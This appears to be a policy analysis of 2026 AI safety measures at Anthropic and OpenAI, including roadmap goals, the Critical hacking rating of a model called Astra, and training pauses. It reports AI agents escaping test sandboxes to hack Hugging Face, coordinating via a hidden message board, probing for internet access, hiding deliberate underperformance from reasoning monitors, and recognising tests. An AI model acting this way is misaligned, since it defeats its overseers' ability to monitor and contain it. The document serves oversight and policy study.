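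On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that the public Constitution was up to date, that it had published alignment results for every model it assessed, and that all recent system cards included evidence from interpretability. It said it had tested its safety arguments with deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had also run the check on training data, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat on another sample also found nothing.

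By its own account, Anthropic met much of the goal but fell short on thorough red-teaming. This is a little surprising given its forecasts. In February it was moderately confident about the interpretability work, which went well, and highly confident about the rest of the alignment testing, which on a plain reading includes the red-teaming. But it also warned then that its exercises up to that point were too limited to count as thorough.

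This check was designed to find only serious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result may mean that the data are clean or that Claude is unable to see what is wrong with them. The second possibility is more worrying for alignment, because a model with a subtle flaw might have trouble recognising the data that caused it. Two clean samples also do not show that the data for Anthropic's next model will be clean. Dropping a check that duplicates others can be sensible, especially if it takes time from better work, but an occasional repeat would take few resources compared with training a model, and Anthropic has not ruled that out.

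The larger loss is that Anthropic no longer has a public deadline for improving its alignment work, while its security, safeguards and policy goals all still have deadlines. Anthropic says it is considering which alignment goals would be most effective and will publish more about this. Until then it promises "at a minimum" to keep updating the Constitution within 90 days. The policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among the measures for models that can automate research, so the work should continue.

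### The goals that remain open

The broadest open goal is the programme of security improvements due on 1 July 2027. Anthropic argues that security depends on the weakest link, so it has to get many small things right. In October it made the goal more ambitious, without moving the date, by adding data centre and platform security to the list. It did so because it was building more of its own data centres and running more of its software directly on servers. However, Anthropic has to achieve only "a strong majority" of the list, and it has not said what fraction that is. It could meet the goal without completing the most difficult items, which may be the weakest links.

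To automate attack investigations, Anthropic wants a system that looks for patterns across many users and conversations. The company has already seen coordinated attempts to use its models for espionage, and blocking single answers does not stop a campaign that spreads its requests over many accounts. The first version will cover "a subset of product surfaces" and look for cyber attacks. A system that works well on one small product could therefore satisfy the goal, so the choice of products will matter.

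The "eyes on everything" goal concerns Anthropic's own staff and models. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for theft, sabotage and manipulated training. In the policy, Anthropic says it will "achieve" this state, but the Roadmap's heading says "moving toward" it, which almost any progress would satisfy. Records that cover only Anthropic's own systems could also miss the start of an incident that begins elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access.

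The two policy goals are easier to meet. The first is a proposal on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them and how they would stay independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company has begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's, so it has some experience to draw on. The second goal is a framework for controlling the pace of AI development. Anthropic will meet it if it publishes either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

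In late November, the latest entry in the Roadmap's log of changes was still dated 19 October. On 30 November Amodei published an early outline for legislation that included both embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. It addresses many of the same issues as the two policy goals, but it is an outline in the chief executive's own essay. If Anthropic later counts the essay towards either goal, it will be worth checking whether the essay resolves the questions about funding, access and independence.

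### The forecast behind the dates

In February, Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams in fields including energy, robotics, weapons and AI. It chose its goals with that possibility in mind and expected to have met most of them by early 2027.

Anthropic had completed only some of its goals when it declared the automated-research threshold met on 10 November. It had finished the security research projects, the red-teaming system and the first set of policy proposals, but not the automated investigations or the records of internal AI work, and it had retired the alignment goal. The records are arguably the most important of these for automated research, because the company would rely on them to notice a model tampering with its successor.

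Two weeks after that announcement, the Roadmap still contained the February forecast. It also still described the danger from novel weapons as damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, although Anthropic had lowered that threshold in its policy in May. These are small lapses, but they make the document a poor guide to what the company now expects.

### What the deadlines have achieved so far

Anthropic itself grades whether it met its goals. Its policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Roadmap, but would not have to ask whether a biological test was enough for a goal that also named chemical weapons. Employees are better placed to object to a generous grade, because they can read the full goals and know some of the work. The policy lets them report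 possible violations anonymously, though a generous grade on a goal that is not a commitment may not count as a violation.

Anthropic's plans for models past the automated-research threshold include Risk Reports on the status of its security research, internal records, alignment assessments and red-teaming. At least one independent expert would review these reports. If Anthropic applies this plan to its next report, it will for the first time ask someone outside the company to comment on several of these goals.

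It is unclear whether the deadlines sped up any of the work. Anthropic finished the red-teaming work early, which is consistent with the deadline having helped, but a company that sells access to its models has other reasons to find jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic itself has doubts about how broadly deadlines help. It decided against a further goal on data retention, saying that other internal processes would advance the work well enough.

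Because Anthropic set deadlines for its goals and had to account for them, the public knows that the mock research environment mostly lacked physical protections, that staff stopped the routine check on training data, and that the alignment red-teaming was less thorough than planned. A company that had promised only to "advance" security and alignment would have had no need to disclose any of this. The red-teaming goal was especially informative because Anthropic said in advance what the result would be compared with, so outsiders can now argue about whether it meets that standard.

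Revising the goals so easily weakens the pressure their dates were supposed to create. If a manager asks another department for help because a public goal is due, that department now knows that Anthropic has moved one deadline ten days before it arrived and retired another goal after its date had passed. Anthropic disclosed each change and gave a plausible explanation. But it has not yet had to write that it missed a goal, so nobody can tell whether it would. The automated investigations and the internal records are both due on 1 January 2027, and Anthropic cannot meet either goal by publishing a document.

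## OpenAI's preparation for Astra, its first model rated Critical for hacking

OpenAI kept its rules, while Anthropic has largely replaced its own with goals and reports. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's strictest rules applied for the first time, to a model called Astra. OpenAI warned the public about Astra's hacking ability in early August, strengthened its safeguards and released the model four weeks later. It also paused some of its training twice that year, once before the release and once after.

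### The Preparedness Framework

The thresholds OpenAI applied to Astra come from the second version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to harm on that scale and sets two thresholds for each.

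| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
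| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and Critical if it creates a new kind of severe harm with no real precedent. OpenAI must secure a High model during development and have safeguards in place before release. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also reduce the risk during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release the model. This makes sense for hacking, because a model under development could attack the company's own systems.

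The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company can specify a safeguard long before the safeguard works. Another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group. The 2023 version tied release to a risk score that took safeguards into account. The second version rates only what the model can do and leaves OpenAI's leaders to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

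### The early warning

By December 2025 OpenAI assumed in its planning that its new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. It released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

In July, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and on the advice of experts.

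OpenAI gave no test results, so outsiders could not judge the evidence. But it published the warning within a day and acted without waiting for proof. It promised isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent. Government agencies and some outside safety organisations would also test the model. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements, while the rest continued.

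Earlier in the week of this warning, OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that they were testing more slowly while they upgraded security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The pause announced on 18 August

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and product work continued. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety. The public learned of the two-week pause only after it had ended, so nobody outside the company could have checked it while it lasted.

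OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra. It then set out three lines of work.

OpenAI's first step was to secure its research environments. It now required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model, and it designed its network controls so that compromising one component would not be enough to gain unauthorised internet access. It would also use its own models to attack these defences continuously. Many Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments, starting with safety research.

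The second was to monitor more of its models' work, including their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. OpenAI had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its current model at the time, used tools. For Astra, it monitored all tool use. Detectors inside the model would flag suspicious activity, and larger automated systems would then examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered.

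The third was alignment. OpenAI said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, improve the systems that reward models, and train models to be more honest about what they had done. It gave no figures or dates for these plans, whereas the 30-minute limits were precise enough that any failure to meet them would be visible.

OpenAI also planned to revise the Preparedness Framework. It wrote of building on the framework but conceded that it needed a broader approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) presented the planned revision as an admission that the framework was outdated, which is a slight overstatement.

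### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It published further details in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day of the release.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI thought this score might be inflated, because Astra's training data probably included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

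The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

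Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

It is debatable whether Astra met the threshold as written, because the definition requires success against "many" well-defended critical systems and OpenAI described two. OpenAI withheld the names of the products and other details to protect software that might still be vulnerable, so it may have had more evidence than it published. If the case was borderline, rating Astra Critical was the cautious choice, because it committed the company to more safeguards. Such a rating could also help a company advertise how powerful its model is, but OpenAI had to delay parts of Astra's development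 and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

The system card placed Astra at High in biology and chemistry and below High in AI self-improvement.

### How well Astra resisted misuse

OpenAI released Astra with several protections against hackers. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to block dangerous answers that got through, and set stricter limits on accounts that looked risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary users could still ask for defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but not for working attacks.

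The system card reports the share of jailbreaks that each tested model refused when other AI models wrote the jailbreaks.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The gap between the models comes partly from how OpenAI built the test. The attacking models wrote their prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Astra's own scores are more informative than the gap, especially because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

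Astra resisted attacks least well in cybersecurity, the one subject in which OpenAI rated it Critical. About 8.5% of attacks there succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why refusals alone would not be enough.

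The test left out the classifiers, which should stop many of the attacks that get past the model. Four outside companies attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak that was serious by OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which layer had blocked them. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got help with building attacks, and the company then took steps to block them. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol but well below the scores in OpenAI's own test.

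Choosing the right people for Daybreak Blue also matters a great deal, because Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved building a demonstration attack for users with that access, compared with 2.4% for ordinary users. Defenders need such demonstrations to find out which flaws are dangerous, but a criminal who took over a defender's account could use them too. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

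### Better behaviour that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's second concern was that Astra might do damage without anyone asking it to. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test that gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Cheating took real effort but was easier than the tasks. At its highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to cheat 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol.

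Outside testers were less reassured. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute could not tell how much these results depended on Astra noticing that the targets were simulated. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that Astra knew it was being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

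Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor, which matters because OpenAI had just promised to monitor more of it. Astra followed arbitrary instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of medium-length samples, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra did this of its own accord, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

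Monitors that could also see the model's actions were much better at catching sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide long and complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra, although for some requests the system can raise an alert but cannot stop the work.

OpenAI released the model mainly because it thought Astra was better aligned than Sol. That is a reasonable argument, but alignment tests are less informative when a model often recognises them, and OpenAI would need monitoring to discover a mistake in the tests. Both kinds of evidence became weaker with Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, published the day after the release, Patience (2026) drew attention to the decline in monitoring. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that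 the model was reliable in other settings.

### The second pause

On 20 September an internal research model gained limited internet access during a training run that was supposed to be offline. It was the first such case OpenAI had reported since its August improvements. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) took the incident as a sign that those improvements had been insufficient.

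The incident tested OpenAI's August promise about monitoring. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, inside the 30-minute limit. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm. Under the August procedure, staff should have paused the run within half an hour unless they could show that the alarm was false, so OpenAI stopped it about two hours late.

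OpenAI admitted that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. It had considered the run safe partly because "the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). After stopping the run, it paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Before the pause could end, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and then attack the system again to look for others.

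OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, in offline environments with stronger controls, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. Tying the pause to conditions was better than fixing its length, since a fixed pause can end before the problem is solved, but only OpenAI could judge whether it had met the conditions. The company also continued to launch products during the pause. On 29 September it added a section to the system card about "dots", a new line of always-on agents powered by Astra.

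### Whether OpenAI followed its rule

Forlini wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. On that reading, the company only partly complied, because it paused just the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI can defend its approach from the text of its framework, which calls for a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its first warning, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. It also held back its largest training run until 28 August, which is more than the literal rule seems to require. But the rule offers little protection, because a company that writes down its safeguards in advance would never have to halt. OpenAI's announcements in August and September describe many measures, but they do not include a standard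 for the Critical level that outsiders could use to test those measures.

Accounts also differed on what had prompted the first pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) attributed the pause to the breach. The dates support eWeek's account of the pause itself. According to Kahn, it began in late July, before OpenAI had its first evidence about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. The evidence about Astra then led to further restrictions and probably lengthened the delay.

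OpenAI recognised the risk, tested its safeguards and limited access before customers could use the model. Inside the company, however, much of the work came after the Hugging Face attack. Its agents had been leaving each other notes on a hidden message board for months before the attack, apparently without OpenAI staff knowing. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that watching what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, it already had the safeguards it needed but had not applied them to its own tests.

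Other companies had similar problems, which makes it harder to blame one firm's carelessness. Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Even so, Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

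The July incident also raises doubt about reserving the framework's strictest development rules for models rated Critical, because a model could break into another company's systems without reaching that level. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that attacked Hugging Face had a lower rating or none. For models rated High, the framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but it is not clear that this covers a model being tested. In August OpenAI promised that the revised framework would unify its safeguards across training and release.

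## Anthropic's six-week delay before training its next model

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment first. He said no incident had caused the delay, whereas both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had followed a security incident. Amodei also announced staff moves, a pause in releases and a short waiting period for new models, and he asked Congress to slow the whole industry down.

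### What Anthropic announced

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei wrote that the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had when it made the decision. But neither Constantin nor Ortutay reports any published test for meeting that standard. The Frontier Safety Roadmap doesn't provide one either, since its broadest security goal is not due until July 2027 and Anthropic retired its alignment goal in October. If training begins in January, outsiders might therefore not know what had improved.

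Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, reports that staff are fixing vulnerabilities, replacing outside software with their own and setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. To improve alignment, they are also cleaning the pretraining data and the tasks used in reinforcement learning. A badly designed task can reward a model for cheating, so cleaning the tasks may prevent some bad behaviour that would be hard to remove later. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but the figure means little unless we know how serious the issues were and how many remain.

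Constantin says dozens of technical staff had already moved from making models more capable to working on alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders. This may matter more than the delay, because those people could keep doing safety work long after January. The company has also delayed some launches because it is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for catching misuse.

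Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. For example, if researchers find a better training method in December, they can still use it in a run that starts in January.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic gave up anything. Amodei announced the delay on the last day of the month in which training had been due to start. One reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be moving its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The METR team now working inside Anthropic might also be able to check, if its access covers training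 schedules and it is free to publish its findings.

Anthropic had also paused training earlier in the year. At the start of September it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This is awkward for the company, which had suggested in August that its guardrails made such a pause unnecessary. In November it at least announced the delay while it was under way, so people can ask in January what the company did with the time.

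### The 14-day waiting period

After training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and the wait may get longer. The delay gives researchers some time to study the new model before they use it to help build its successor.

Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. The second judgment will often be hard, because work that makes a model more reliable can serve both safety and sales. Because the wait begins after training, it also would not cover earlier use inside the company, such as the staff's use of Mythos while it was still in development. The company could close this gap by applying the same restriction to unfinished versions.

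### The case for slowing down

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI's help explained much of the speedup, as Ortutay reports.

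Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

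The incident is better evidence for strengthening containment than for slowing the industry, since OpenAI concluded that safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the attack. But Anthropic had less severe incidents of its own. If several well-funded companies are failing to contain their models, their safeguards are probably not keeping up, and more time would help the companies improve them.

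When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little use for the extra time, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models, however, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

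He proposed to gain this time in three steps. Companies would first give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In September Anthropic committed only to the first step, so the November delay went further than it had promised.

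### Five principles for a law

In the November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law for frontier AI based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
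4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this wait substantially.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is meant to separate acceptable uses of AI in AI development from dangerous ones. Companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data or to make their chips' calculations more efficient, and Amodei sees no problem with this. At the other extreme, he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor, which would then build another, with no human involvement or understanding. A waiting period covers all work on capabilities for a limited time, so no one has to decide which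 uses are acceptable.

The fifth principle closely resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but as a law it would also bind the company's competitors. Officials would still have to judge whether safeguards were adequate, and critics dispute whether anyone can yet do that well.

Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than the federal law in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with that law. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

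### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Waiting periods did better. The project looked at two milestones: an AI as good at AI research as the best humans, which would fully automate the field, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Separately, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's latest model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

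| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

These estimates rest on generous assumptions. Lifland reached the figure of 60 to 90 days by assuming that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could make many small improvements without waiting. The 14-day estimates depend on the wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide distributions, so the real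 effects could be much larger or smaller.

Gould and Bostock explain that even a 60-day wait gains little because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In an invented example where better models double the pace of research every six months, a company whose models are always 14 days out of date would work at about 95% of full speed and lose around 19 days a year. With a 60-day lag, it would work at about 80% and lose around 74 days. These figures exclude the further slowdown that occurs when slower research delays the next model.

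Postponing one pretraining run has even less effect, because researchers keep the tools they already have. They can continue testing ideas at small scale and use what they learn in the run that starts in January. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. A simulation might underestimate the effect if, for example, it overstated how well small experiments can substitute for a full-sized run.

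On these figures, Anthropic would make up nearly all of the six weeks, but Amodei expects it to make up far less. Both could be right, because Amodei seems to be describing the schedule for the next model, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities will arrive. The next model might come out a month late and delay those capabilities by at most a few days.

The small number is a fair objection to the claim that the delay slows AI down, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic mainly wanted from the delay. Six weeks of security work before the new weights exist could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day they would have without the delay. The value depends on how much of that work staff finish by January, and Anthropic has given outsiders little information to judge that.

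The modelling is more damaging to the September essay. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide it. But their calculation covers only the waiting period. If the government used the fifth principle to block a training run until safeguards improved, the delay could be much longer, depending on its thresholds and how strictly it applied them.

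### Whether Anthropic should race at all

Amodei defends Anthropic's position near the front of the industry with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that the company puts pressure on others to adopt responsible practices by showing that they are possible. For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

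Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, but leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this harm outweighs the benefit. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. The recruitment story worries him a little too, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about its practices.

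The delay could test the theory. If other companies postpone training to improve their security, or start their own waiting periods, Amodei will have some evidence that when one company makes a sacrifice, others follow. They have had little time to do so so far. The day before his announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large advance in its Gemini models.

Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The AI Futures Project disagrees about how long safety will take. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough.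 The project favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the project would favor resuming work as slowly as possible without losing.

The disagreement is partly about what happens if one careful company stops. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated Amodei's side with rough numbers. If rapid development has an 80% chance of going well under Anthropic but only 60% under its competitors, stopping alone seems to make a good outcome less likely. But Anthropic's choice could change both percentages. Its presence may lower them if it makes everyone move faster, as Mowshowitz fears, and a pause might raise them if it persuaded others to pause.

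Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. He assumed that six more generations of Claude models would bring AI to the point where the company could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He meant this total to be generous, since it assumes no progress during the waits, and Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days suggests that it was.

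A company could also pause for a limited time. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, published four weeks before Amodei's essay, Irving (2026) proposed that a company stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if others did not follow. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which would be easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else. Anthropic's delay has some of these features, including the staff moves, but it covers the pretraining of one generation and does not depend on how rivals respond. Irving sees promises that do depend on rivals as difficult because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others were doing, which companies tend not to do.

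### Whether the motives are commercial

Well before the delay, some critics doubted that AI companies wanted to slow down. In June Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics then called the statement virtue signalling, accused the industry of regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit the companies they regulate), and asked why companies wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

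The delay partly answers the last question, because Anthropic did stop something. But its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. His reason for the difference is that a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law would hold everyone back equally. Critics can still reply that Anthropic has asked others to accept a restriction it will not adopt first.

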